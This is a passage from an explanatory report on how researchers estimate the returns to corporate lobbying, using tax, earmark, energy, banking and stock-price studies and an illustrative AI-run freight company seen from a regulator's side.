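The cost of the lobbying is harder to measure, because lobbying reports do not divide spending by issue. For example, one lobbying firm reported $260,000 of work for the computer maker Dell in the second half of 2004 on five subjects, including tax, cyber security and a navy computer network. Alexander and colleagues collected their figures by hand from Senate lobbying records, election finance records and annual reports. The press release describes the total as spending on tax lobbying, which could include work on other tax provisions. If so, the study overstates the cost, which lowers its estimated return.

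The savings figure is more generous because it ignores the foreign tax that companies could subtract from their US bill. It equals 30% of the money the 93 companies brought home, the full difference between the normal US rate of 35% and the holiday rate of 5.25%. The median company in Chen and colleagues' sample paid about 25.6% abroad, so it would normally have owed another 9.4% at home. The holiday saved it 8 cents per dollar of profit, rather than the 30 cents that the figure implies. But the companies with the most money abroad may have paid much lower foreign rates. A quarter of the sample paid 11.4% or less.

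The figure also depends on the assumption that the companies would have brought the same money home without a holiday. Many would probably have left it abroad and paid no tax on it for years, and several borrowed to use the holiday. A Senate committee later estimated that the holiday cost the Treasury at least $3.3 billion in net revenue over ten years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. companies push hard for lower tax*.

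| Way of valuing the holiday | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Full cut in the tax rate | $62.5 billion | $221 |
| Companies had paid 11.4% abroad | $41.8 billion | $148 |
| Companies had paid 25.6% abroad | $16.6 billion | $59 |
| Net loss to the Treasury | At least $3.3 billion | At least $12 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the Treasury's loss covers every company that used the holiday, and companies may have valued early access to their cash. But the ratio is more than 90 percent lower in the last row than in the first, even though the lobbying is the same.

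### How much of the saving lobbying caused

The other 383 companies in the study brought home about $90 billion. At the full rate cut, they saved roughly $27 billion, although Alexander and colleagues did not find that they had lobbied for the cut. The law offered the same rate to everyone, so a company did not need to lobby to benefit. Lobbying could help a company only by making the law more likely to pass or by improving the law's terms.

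The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million lobbying for the tax holiday and saved more than $2 billion, or about $235 for each dollar spent. If Congress would have passed the same law anyway, Lilly gained nothing from its lobbying. If the lobbying raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, it was worth about $20 million, or $2.35 per dollar. Lilly would have broken even at an increase of about 0.4 points. Nobody knows how much the lobbying changed the chance of passage, and it can't be calculated from the ratio of savings to spending.

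Comparing companies that lobbied with those that did not would not solve the problem, because of selection bias. Companies with more money abroad had more reason to lobby and would have saved more whether or not they lobbied. The 93 lobbying companies brought home an average of $2.2 billion each, and the others about $235 million.

Alexander and colleagues also studied a campaign that had succeeded. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) that the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate, so nobody knows whether such a return is normal. In 2011 Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and others formed a coalition to seek a second tax holiday. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Cuts on Repatriation Earnings as Economic Stimulus* lists at least six such bills introduced in Congress. The companies spent $760,000 on the initiative, according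 to Chen and colleagues, and gave up in March 2012. The Center for Public Integrity's count, which includes lobbying by the member companies, is in the millions of dollars. On either count, the companies got nothing back for their spending. If nine equally expensive campaigns failed for every one that succeeded like the 2004 campaign, the average benefit would fall from $221 per dollar to $22.

The same problem affects *Lobbying and declining corporate tax burdens* (2013), published by the open-government group Sunlight Foundation. The paper calculated a return of 2,069% for seven companies. It compared their 2010 taxes with what they would have owed at their 2007 tax rates, found a saving of $11 billion, and assumed for the calculation that lobbying produced all of it. But the seven were the companies whose taxes had gone down. Their lobbying reports named 491 tax bills, and a fall in a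 company's tax rate does not show which of those bills, if any, contributed to it.

The calculated return also depends on which years of lobbying are counted. George's *U.S. Multinationals Benefiting from GOP Tax Overhaul Spent $82 Million Lobbying This* covers multinationals that benefited from the 2017 tax law, which also changed the taxation of foreign profits. They spent $82 million on lobbying in 2017 but $950 million since 2008, on all subjects. Dividing the same tax saving by the first figure gives a return more than eleven times as large as dividing it by the second.

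### What another dollar of lobbying might bring

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how a company's savings from the 2004 tax holiday changed with its lobbying spending. They studied 511 multinationals that had operated since at least 1998 and had their own political action committees. They needed a factor that would affect a company's lobbying but not the amount of money it had abroad, because companies lobby for many reasons. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had previously given the most. A company with a conservative ally should need to lobby less for a tax cut, because that ally already favours one.

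For the median company, with about $5.1 billion in assets, spending $1 million more on lobbying than in the previous two-year Congress was associated with $32.35 million of tax savings. This headline figure depends on a weak link between the ally's ideology and the change in lobbying. The usual test of that link gave a score of 2.79, and researchers generally want at least about 9. When the paper used the level of spending instead of the change, the score was 39.59 and the savings from $1 million of lobbying fell to $7.21 million. Chen and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds because the estimates leave out lobbying in earlier years.

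Correcting for selection explains less of the gap between $221 and $32.35 than it appears to. Chen and colleagues subtracted foreign taxes, while Alexander and colleagues apparently did not. Without that subtraction, the $32.35 would be about $120, so the treatment of foreign taxes accounts for nearly half of the gap.

The new estimates may still reflect which companies had money abroad. Alexander and colleagues found that industry was one of the best predictors of how much a company brought home, but Chen and colleagues did not control for industry. If drug makers had more foreign profits than oil companies and allies who were less conservative, the difference in profits would look like an effect of lobbying.

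The equation also implies sharply diminishing returns. It uses the cube root of spending, so a company must spend eight times as much to double its savings. On the lower estimate, the first $1 million of lobbying saves $7.21 million, but the next $7 million saves only the same amount, or about $1.03 per dollar. Chen and colleagues chose the cube root because a few companies spend far more than the rest and many do not change their spending at all. The falling return therefore results partly from this choice, and other evidence would have to confirm it.

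### Lobbying and ordinary tax bills

A single tax holiday may be a poor guide to normal years. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked at all US companies with public financial statements and asked whether those that lobbied more in one year paid a lower effective tax rate in the next. A company's effective tax rate is the share of its profits that it pays in tax. In simplified form, they estimated

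tax rate this year = a + b × lobbying last year + other factors

The other factors include a term for each company and a term for each year. The company terms remove lasting differences between companies, such as a drug maker's permanent access to research tax credits, and the year terms remove changes that affect every company. In effect, the method tests whether a company's tax rate falls after its own lobbying rises.

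Richter and colleagues found that a 1% increase in lobbying lowered the tax rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for the average company that lobbies. De Figueiredo and Richter put the figure at 1.07 points and report that the result held when they corrected for companies' decisions to lobby.

An effect this large is hard to believe for anything beyond tiny changes. A company paying a 35% tax rate could eliminate its tax bill by raising its lobbying by about a third, yet companies sometimes double their lobbying in a year and still pay tax. Either the effect shrinks very quickly as the increase in lobbying grows, or the published wording overstates it.

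The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size, but the direction has another possible explanation. De Figueiredo and Richter acknowledge that companies that already lobby may lobby more when they see a good opportunity. For example, if Congress is about to renew a tax credit, the companies that use it might lobby harder that year. Their taxes would fall the next year even if Congress would have renewed the credit without their lobbying.

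Sunlight Foundation's *Lobby more, pay less in taxes* (2012) found a much smaller relationship among 200 companies. Each additional $1 million of lobbying from 2007 to 2009 was associated with a 2010 tax rate 0.07 percentage points lower. For a company with $1 billion in annual profits, that difference would be worth $700,000 a year, so the lobbying would pay for itself only if the lower rate lasted more than a year. Because the analysis compares different companies, the relationship may reflect lasting differences between them rather than an effect of lobbying.

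One such difference is how much machinery and equipment companies own. *Capital-Based Corporate Tax Benefits* (Arayavechkit, Saffie and Shin, 2018) finds that companies that lobby use more capital and pay lower tax rates than those that do not. The paper's explanation is that they lobby for tax benefits tied to capital and then invest too much. But a company with many factories would receive more of these benefits even if it never lobbied, so the lower tax rate alone does not show that lobbying worked.

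### Why companies do not spend more

If lobbying really returned $220 per dollar, companies should spend more on it until the return fell to an ordinary level. The economist Gordon Tullock raised a similar puzzle about election money in 1972, when campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions affected hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found that political spending was still small relative to the value of the policies at stake. Campaigns raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a programme worth more than $5 billion to them over five years, or about $26,000 per dollar contributed. Legal limits did not explain the low spending, since only 4% of contributions from political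 action committees to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum. Forty percent of the 500 largest companies had no such committee.

Ansolabehere and colleagues' main answer is that donations buy little influence. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how members of Congress vote and found that in three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor. They also compared each member's votes over time and found that changes in business and union donations made no detectable difference. They argue that individuals, who gave most of the money, donate mainly because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as people give to charity.

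This explains election donations better than lobbying. Companies pay lobbyists from corporate funds, and interest groups spend several times as much on lobbying as on donations. Any enjoyment managers get from meeting famous politicians is unlikely to account for billions of dollars in spending. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that donations may help a group get a meeting where its lobbyists can make their case.

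Companies may also use forms of influence that do not appear as spending. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, take the example of American agriculture, which received $22 billion in subsidies in 2000 after giving less than $3.7 million to campaigns. That is about $6,000 per dollar. But agriculture also had about 4 million voters, and Bombardini and Trebbi estimate that a politician would have to spend up to $400 on campaigning to win each vote. Counting those votes as part of the price gives

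$22 billion ÷ ($3.7 million + 4 million × $400) ≈ $13.70

A large employer may get its way with a small lobbying budget because politicians worry about its workers' votes. An AI-run company with few employees would lack this advantage and might need to spend more to have the same influence.

Free-riding can also keep spending low while the return stays high. The 383 companies that apparently did not lobby for the tax holiday still benefited from it.

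For a company that already lobbies, the benefit of spending more may run out quickly. De Figueiredo and Richter describe the argument that legislators have little time and want particular information, so more lobbying adds nothing once they are persuaded. Opponents can also match a company's spending, and many campaigns fail. Kang's estimate of the return to energy companies, which accounts for lobbying's small effect on a policy's chances, is about 140%, still high but far below 22,000%.

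### Reading one company's ratio

A very high ratio is therefore weak evidence of unusual influence. For a general tax cut, it mostly shows that the company had a lot of taxable profit and spent little on lobbying.

The ratio can point an observer toward the wrong company. Suppose a lower licence fee saves each of twenty freight companies $1 million, and one of them is run by AI. The AI-run company spent $400,000 lobbying for the lower fee, and the others spent $200,000 each. The AI-run company therefore saved $2.50 per dollar of lobbying, while each competitor saved $5. An official looking for suspiciously high returns would investigate the competitors and overlook the company that spent twice as much as any of them.

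A benefit that goes to only one company deserves more attention. If the agency exempted only the AI-run company from a $5 million fee, the official would want to know why, regardless of whether the company had spent $50,000 or $500,000 on lobbying. The reason might be ordinary and legal, such as an exemption for electric trucks that no other company operates yet.

The official can rely more safely on the amount at stake than on the ratio. A company that spends $400,000 for a 10% chance of saving $10 million has a sound commercial reason, since the chance is worth $1 million. If it spent the same amount to escape the $10,000-a-year inspections in the earlier example, it would take 40 years to recover the money, even if success were certain.

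## Estimates that correct for who chooses to lobby

Spending $400,000 for a 10% chance of saving $10 million makes commercial sense, but the official cannot observe the 10% chance. Researchers have a similar difficulty, because they can see what a company spent and received but not what it would have received without lobbying. Some look for outside events that changed how much organizations lobbied. Others build a mathematical model of the decision to lobby and fit it to real spending. Most of their estimates are far below the 22,000% return on lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday, and one study finds no overall gain.

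### How a useless lobbyist can appear to earn a high return

Suppose 100 freight companies each apply for a $1 million grant. Half have strong applications with a 90% chance of success, and half have weak ones with a 10% chance. A lobbyist charges $40,000 and has no effect on any decision. Managers with a strong case are more eager to have someone present it, so 40 of them hire the lobbyist, compared with 10 managers with a weak case.

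| | Strong applications | Weak applications | Expected grants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired the lobbyist | 40 | 10 | 37 | 74% |
| Did not | 10 | 40 | 13 | 26% |

The lobbyist's clients succeed 48 percentage points more often, which is worth $480,000 to each of them. Dividing that by the fee gives an apparent return of $12 per dollar, although the lobbyist achieved nothing. A researcher who compared strong applicants only with each other would find no difference, but datasets seldom record how strong an application is.

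Company size causes a similar error. Large companies lobby more, and they also win more government business because they have more to sell. In the unpublished paper *The Market for Political Influence*, Shah calculates that organizations that lobbied received $63 in federal contracts for every dollar they spent on lobbying between 2008 and 2014. For the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, the figure was over $600. The US military would buy weapons from them even if they had no lobbyists, and Shah accepts that selection explains part of the ratio.

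These are cases of selection bias. Endogeneity is the broader problem, in which lobbying and its supposed result share a cause, or the result influences the lobbying. Suppose each company that wins a grant spends $20,000 of it on lobbyists the following year. Grants and lobbying would then rise together, even if the lobbying never won a grant. The Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise's *The Returns to Lobbying*, which summarizes research by the economist Steven Gordon, warns that local governments may also be more likely to lobby after winning federal money.

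Opposition can bias the estimates too. Kang tracked 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008. None of the 78 policies that the main energy groups ignored became law, but 4.4% of those that only opponents lobbied on did. This is probably because opponents save their effort for policies with a real chance, not because lobbying against a policy helps it pass. Policies with supporters also passed more often when they had opponents. Of the policies that both sides lobbied on, 13.8% passed, compared with 8.4% of those with only supporters.

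Lobbying can also look harmful when companies lobby because they are in trouble. If a company lobbies because foreign competitors are taking its customers, its sales may fall while its lobbying rises. The errors can go in either direction, so an observer cannot correct a published return by reducing it by a fixed percentage.

### What an instrument does

One remedy is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes how much organizations lobby but has no other connection with the result. Chen and colleagues used the political ally's ideology as their instrument.

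Suppose the lobbyist opens offices in half of the country's towns and chooses the towns by lottery. In towns with an office, 70% of freight companies hire the lobbyist, compared with 30% elsewhere. The lottery makes the applications about equally strong in both groups of towns, so any difference in success should come from the lobbying. The calculation is

effect of lobbying = difference in success rate ÷ difference in share that lobby

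If companies in both groups succeed equally often, the estimated effect is zero, as it should be if the lobbyist has no effect. If companies near an office succeed 4 percentage points more often, hiring the lobbyist raises the chance of success by 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 percentage points.

A good instrument has to change lobbying noticeably, which researchers can check. It must also affect the result only through lobbying, which they usually have to defend by argument. Suppose the lobbyist chose towns with good railway links instead of holding a lottery, and those links raise a company's chance of a grant by 2 points. The formula would then give an effect of 2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 points, even though the lobbyist is useless. A weak instrument magnifies small errors like this one. If the offices had changed the share of companies that lobby by only 5 points instead of 40, the same flaw would give an effect of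 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 points.

### University earmarks and overhead rates

An earmark is money that Congress sets aside for a named project or recipient. Earmarks suit this research because each has a dollar value and a known beneficiary. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) estimated how many more earmarks universities won when they lobbied more.

De Figueiredo and Silverman used the university's overhead rate as their instrument, according to *Rent seeking in academia* (2005), a blog post that quotes an account of the study. The overhead rate is the percentage a university adds to its research grants to pay for buildings and administration. A higher rate presumably leaves the university with more money to spend as it likes, including on lobbyists. They used the differences in lobbying that came from differences in these rates, and found that an extra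 dollar of lobbying went with an extra $1.56 of earmarks.

The benefit depended heavily on who represented the university in Congress. If its member of the House of Representatives sat on the Appropriations Committee, which drafts spending bills, 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmarks. If one of its senators sat on the equivalent Senate committee, the same increase in lobbying brought 3.5% more. For universities with neither connection, many estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

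In a 2002 draft, de Figueiredo and Silverman estimated that lobbying returned an average of $11 to $17 per dollar for universities represented on the Senate Appropriations Committee and $20 to $36 for those represented on its House counterpart. The draft could not rule out that these universities lobbied until one more dollar of spending brought in only one more dollar, which is compatible with a much higher average return. Most universities represented on either committee did not lobby at all.

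Universities with a representative on one of the committees also spent less on lobbying than those without. An overseer who ranked universities by spending would therefore put some of the best-connected ones near the bottom, and the same could be true of companies.

The instrument could fail if overhead rates reflect something else that attracts earmarks. A university with expensive laboratories may need a high rate, and Congress may also find it an attractive place to fund a research centre. Kang also objects to two of De Figueiredo and Silverman's assumptions. The first is that a university that did not lobby would receive no earmarks, which may overstate the return. The second is that universities do not compete for the same money. If one university's gain is another's loss, lobbying can be profitable for each without raising total earmarks.

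### Local governments and house prices

American cities and counties also lobbied for earmarks before Congress banned earmarks in 2011. These local governments make a cleaner test than companies because they cannot form political action committees and nearly all their lobbying was for earmarks.

Simple comparisons made lobbying by local governments look very profitable. Treasure Island, a city in Florida, needed a new bridge in 2003 and hired the lobbying firm Alcalde & Fay for $5,000 a month. The city eventually received more than $1.5 million for sewers and other repairs. The New York Times examined 44 of the firm's local government clients and calculated that they received an average of $18.41 in earmarks for each dollar they spent on lobbying.

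*The Returns to Lobbying* (Gordon 2019) uses local house prices as an instrument for lobbying spending. Local governments depend on property taxes, so when prices began to fall in the mid-2000s, many sought federal money. From 2003 to 2006, counties with falling prices had spent about as much on lobbying as counties with rising prices. Between 2006 and 2007, those with falling prices raised their spending by roughly 700% on average, while the others cut theirs.

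Gordon found no evidence that lobbying increased earmarks overall. Among governments that received an earmark, those that lobbied more received larger ones, but this finding is less secure because the recipients are a selected group.

The working paper reached a more favourable conclusion about lobbying. According to the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, it estimated that an average government that already lobbied gained $5 in earmarks for each extra dollar it spent on lobbying. But an extra 1% of lobbying, which cost $1,527 on average, raised the chance of winning any earmark by an amount worth only about $964, so a government lobbying for its first earmark got back an estimated 63 cents per dollar.

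House prices could affect earmarks other than through lobbying. If members of Congress steered money to places hit hard by the housing crash, Gordon's method would count some of that money as a return to lobbying. This would overstate the return, so the finding of no overall gain would still stand. But the method could also understate the return, because a city short of money might have had to postpone projects for which it could have sought an earmark.

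### Companies and committee seats

Huneeus and Kim studied companies using changes in who sat on congressional committees. For each company, they calculated what share of the bills it had lobbied on went to each committee, then checked whether politicians from the state where the company has its headquarters sat on those committees.

Suppose 60% of a freight company's bills went to the Commerce Committee and 10% to the Finance Committee. If a senator from its home state moves from Finance to Commerce, the company's score on the instrument rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Lobbying should now be more worthwhile, because a home-state senator sits on the committee that handles most of the company's bills.

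Without the instrument, 10% more lobbying is associated with about 0.4% more revenue. Using the instrument raises the estimate about sevenfold, to about 3%, or to 2.3% if the data begin after 2007. In the grant example, by contrast, correcting for selection lowered the estimate to zero. Huneeus and Kim's model can account for the increase if the companies best at producing goods are also best at lobbying.

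A simple check suggests the corrected figure is too high. The companies in Lincoln's sample that ever lobbied averaged $8.7 billion in yearly sales, and average lobbying spending was $1.92 million a year. For a company with both averages, 10% more lobbying would cost $192,000 and, by that figure, raise revenue by $261 million, or about $1,360 per dollar spent. Revenue is not profit, but few companies would pass up an opportunity like that.

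Huneeus and Kim consider several ways the instrument could fail. They found no companies that moved their headquarters to follow a politician, and almost no sign that companies changed their lobbying in anticipation of committee moves. They also argue that seniority, elections and party negotiations decide who gets which committee seat.

A senator on the right committee can directly help a local company that has not increased its lobbying, and none of these checks rules this out. A study by Knight, cited by the Institute for the Study of Free Enterprise, found that districts with a member on the House transportation committee received more project grants. If companies benefit in the same way, Huneeus and Kim's method counts the senator's help as an effect of lobbying.

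Two other papers make a large effect harder to believe. *Committee assignments and the value of corporate political connections* (2017) uses the sudden deaths of legislators to estimate that almost all the value of a connection comes from influence beyond the legislator's committee posts. *Is Lobbying Valuable* separates the effect of lobbying from differences in which firms choose to lobby, and finds that lobbying is associated with lower firm value.

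Huneeus and Kim also changed their estimate of how lobbying affects the productivity of the whole US economy. In their 2018 draft, they estimated that lobbying lowers productivity by 22%. In a later version, they estimate that eliminating lobbying would raise it by 6%.

### Banks that lobby face fewer penalties

Overseers have a more direct interest in whether lobbying protects companies from enforcement. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin an enforcement action against an American bank that lobbied. If regulators acted against 100 of every 1,000 banks that did not lobby, they would act against about 55 of every 1,000 comparable banks that did.

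Lambert found that the lobbying banks took more risks and performed worse than the others, which counts against the innocent explanation that well-run banks lobby more and break fewer rules. The result also held when Lambert used instruments to allow for the possibility that banks lobbied because they expected trouble with regulators.

Regulators may still have had good reasons to hold back. For example, a bank's lobbyists might have explained why a problem was less serious than it looked from outside. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a brief on the study, presents favouritism as the better explanation but says that information may also have contributed.

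Lambert's finding makes the freight official's job harder. If the AI-run company lobbies the agency and then receives fewer penalties, it may be doing what human-run banks already do. The agency's penalty record would also be an unreliable guide to the company's conduct, because lobbying may have influenced the penalties.

### What Kang's model of energy lobbying implies

Good instruments are rare, so Kang used structural estimation instead. In this method, the researcher makes assumptions about how companies decide to lobby, writes them as equations, and finds the parameter values that best reproduce the companies' observed behavior.

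Kang's model treats the coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewable energy groups as four coalitions. Each coalition first decides whether to lobby on a policy, which has a fixed starting cost, and then decides how much to spend. With one supporter and no opponents, the policy's chance of becoming law is

p = (π + βs^γ) ÷ (1 + βs^γ)

Here π is the chance without lobbying, s is the amount spent, and β measures how effective the spending is. The exponent γ determines how quickly the effect of each extra dollar shrinks as spending grows. Kang estimates γ at 0.29, so doubling the spending increases βs^γ by about 22%.

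Lobbying reports do not break down spending by policy, so Kang had to infer the amounts. Kang assumes that a coalition keeps spending until one more dollar would raise its expected benefit by only one dollar. Kang combines this assumption with the coalitions' total spending and the list of policies they lobbied on to estimate the spending on a typical policy and the value of that policy to each coalition.

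On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. When opposing groups both lobbied, they canceled out about 20% of each other's effects, but the effects were tiny even without opposition. Lobbying coalitions still earned average returns of 137% to 152%, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to them.

The table shows what a coalition lobbying alone on a $500 million policy would get for different amounts of spending. It assumes the most favourable starting point for each side, which is a policy that would otherwise have no chance of passing for supporters and one that would otherwise be certain to pass for opponents.

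| Spending | Supporter's gain in probability | Value | Opponent's cut in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $25,000 | 0.12 points | $600,000 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.40 points | $2 million |
| $3 million | 0.05 points | $250,000 | 1.2 points | $6 million |

An opponent who spends $3 million therefore gets back about $6 million in expected value, while a supporter who spends the same amount gets back only $250,000. The $6 million is a best case. Only 8.4% of the policies in the study became law, and spending $3 million against a policy with that chance of passing would lower the chance by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $500,000. The 1.2-point estimate is also imprecise, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

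These figures fit the small amounts the coalitions spent on each policy. The coal coalition spent an average of about $292,000 per policy, although it valued a typical policy at $802 million.

### How far to trust the energy estimates

The high average return follows partly from the assumption that coalitions spend until the last dollar brings in just one dollar. If γ is 0.29, the average dollar must then bring in about 1 ÷ 0.29, or roughly $3.50. Starting costs and the reactions of other coalitions can reduce this average. Kang's final estimate is equivalent to $2.37 to $2.52 back per dollar spent.

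If managers lobby too much because they enjoy meeting politicians, the true return is lower than Kang's estimate. The model cannot measure such waste because it assumes there is none. Kang's estimates therefore cannot serve as a baseline for an official who wants to know whether an AI-run company wastes more on lobbying than human-run companies do.

The policy values are estimates too, but Kang could compare some of them with spending amounts stated in the bills. For 27 policies, the bills stated how much the government would spend on private organizations, an average of $736 million per policy. Most of this money was for renewable energy, and the model's estimate for a policy that directly affects the renewables coalition is $770 million. The model is less accurate for policies nobody lobbied on. It predicts that 5.4% of them would become law, but none did.

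Kang also considers whether lobbying might produce returns later. Of the 493 policies that failed, Congress enacted only two in the next four years, both after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. But the study covers only policies that appeared in a bill, so it misses the large gains a company makes when it persuades a legislator never to introduce a policy that would harm it.

Kang's curve implies that spending $400,000 against a rule otherwise certain to pass would cut its chance of passing by about 0.7 percentage points. The freight company would break even only if the rule would cost it about $60 million. The official should not apply that threshold directly, because one agency deciding on a licence may be much easier to persuade than Congress.

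### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

A major bill can attract far more lobbying money than a typical energy policy. The Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the House in 2009 but failed in the Senate, would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago.

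Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, began by estimating what each listed company stood to gain or lose from a climate bill. They tracked the bill's chances of passing with a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. If a company's shares fell by 1% whenever those chances rose by 10 percentage points, the bill would presumably cost the company about 10% of its value. They then compared these stakes with the companies' lobbying and used a model of competing lobbyists to estimate lobbying's effect on the bill.

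They concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. EPIC puts the chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. In another, apparently earlier, version of the study, Rode reports a fall of up to 12 points and average returns to companies of more than 400%.

Companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Kang also finds that opponents have the advantage, although it disappears when the model uses a different formula for the chance of passage. Kang cites interviews by Baumgartner and colleagues that suggest opponents have the advantage because they need to win at only one stage, while supporters have to win at every stage, from the committees to the president.

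This advantage matters when an official judges the freight company's spending against its goal. If the company is trying to stop a new inspection rule, it has the easier task, and a modest budget may be a good investment. If it is trying to abolish existing inspections, it needs to have more at stake to justify the same spending.

The 13-point effect seems far larger than Kang's average of 0.05 points, but spending on the climate bill was also far larger. The $700 million attributed to the bill is more than 1,500 times the amount that the four energy coalitions together spent on each policy they lobbied on, which was about $450,000, though some of the $700 million probably paid for work on other bills.

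Meng and Rode estimate that the lobbying had an expected cost to society of $60 billion, because it made a climate law that would have brought large benefits less likely. If that is right, each dollar of lobbying caused more than $80 of expected harm, even though ordinary companies spent it for commercial reasons. The estimate depends on one bill in unusual circumstances. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists other events that hurt the bill, including Senator Ted Kennedy's death and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

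### Comparing the returns

The estimates below include the main tax-holiday figures for comparison. The estimates measure different things, so a larger number does not always mean a better investment. For example, a dollar of earmarks goes directly to the recipient, but a dollar of contracts or revenue comes with the cost of doing the work.

| Study | Setting | Method | Estimated return | Chief weakness |
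|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | No correction | $221 per dollar | Credits lobbying with the whole tax saving |
| Chen and colleagues | 2004 tax holiday | Instrument: a political ally's ideology | $7 to $32 per extra dollar | Weak instrument behind the higher figure |
| Shah | Federal contracts | No correction | $63 of contracts per dollar | Contractors would win much of the work anyway |
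| de Figueiredo and Silverman | University earmarks | Instrument: overhead rates | $1.56 per extra dollar; more with a committee connection | Rates may reflect research facilities that attract earmarks |
| Gordon | Local government earmarks | Instrument: house prices | No overall gain; larger awards among winners | The housing crash may have affected earmarks directly |
| Huneeus and Kim | Listed companies | Instrument: committee seats | 3% more revenue for 10% more lobbying | Senators can help companies that do not lobby more |
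| Lambert | Bank supervision | Instruments | Enforcement action 44.7% less likely | Lobbyists may have given regulators useful information |
| Kang | Energy policies | Structural model | 137% to 152% on average | Assumes that companies spend the right amount |
| Rode | Waxman-Markey bill | Structural model with market forecasts | More than 400% on average | One unusual bill |

Some of these figures are average returns and others are marginal. Kang's 137% to 152% is an average over all the money a coalition spent on a policy, and the same model assumes that the last dollar earned no profit. De Figueiredo and Silverman's $1.56 is a marginal return, the more relevant kind for judging the extra $200,000 that the AI-run freight company spent.

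## What stock prices say about political connections and lobbying

Each estimate so far covers one kind of benefit, such as an earmark or a tax saving. A company's share price should reflect every kind, including favours that don't appear in public records, because investors pay for expected profits, whatever their source. When news strengthens or breaks a company's tie to a politician, the change in its share price therefore indicates what investors think the tie is worth.

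### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a share price moves, beyond what the market explains, when unexpected news arrives. Researchers first use past returns to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Then they calculate, for each day around the event,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns. "Abnormal" refers only to the share price, not to unusual lobbying. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) estimates α and β from 250 trading days, about a year, ending 30 days before the event. The gap helps keep early rumours out of the estimate.

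Suppose an old friend of a listed freight company's chief executive unexpectedly becomes transport secretary. The company's α is 0.1% and its β is 1.5.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | −2.0% | −2.9% | −1.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | −0.5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 2.5%. The second day adds to it even though the shares fell, because they fell less than predicted. If the company was worth $2 billion before the news, investors valued the appointment at about $50 million.

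The $50 million would understate the friendship's value if investors had expected the appointment. Milyo (2012) explains in *Stock Market Reactions to Political Events* that share prices already include whatever investors expect. If they had thought the appointment 60% likely, the $50 million would be only the remaining 40% of the friendship's value, and the full value would be $125 million.

### Indonesia and the 47-country study

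The best-known event study of political connections, Fisman's (2001) *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, examined six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Indonesian President Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange. A consulting firm had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Companies belonging to Suharto's children scored 5. Fisman compared the share prices of 79 listed companies in these groups.

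The more dependent companies did worse in all six episodes. The gap was widest in July 1996, when returns were 0.95 percentage points lower for each step up the scale, a difference of 3.8 points between the top and the bottom. Fisman found no relationship between dependence and returns when the government floated the currency in August 1997, so the dependent companies were not simply more sensitive to bad news.

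A rumour of illness only raises the chance that a president will go, so the market's reaction reflects only part of a connection's value. To estimate the full value, Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would fall if Suharto died suddenly, and the most common answer was 20%. From the six episodes, he estimated that in a fall that large, companies' returns would be about 5.8 percentage points lower for each step up the scale, or 23 points lower for the most dependent companies than for the least.

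The 23-point figure is about six times the largest gap Fisman observed, and he acknowledges that it goes far beyond the data. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the figure as the average share of a connected firm's value, but it is the difference between firms at the two ends of the scale. When Suharto left office in May 1998, there was no systematic link between dependence and returns. Riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package make that event hard to interpret, and Suharto's successor was a longtime ally.

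Political connections are worth less to companies where institutions are stronger. *Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2006) studied 47 countries and found that a company's value rose significantly when it announced a new political connection. An earlier version, *Politically connected firms* (2002), covered 42 countries. It counted a company as connected if a top director or a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes was a member of parliament, a minister or someone close to a leading politician. Only 532 of 19,884 listed companies qualified, but they made up nearly 8% of total market value. New connections raised company value in highly corrupt countries but added nothing where corruption was low.

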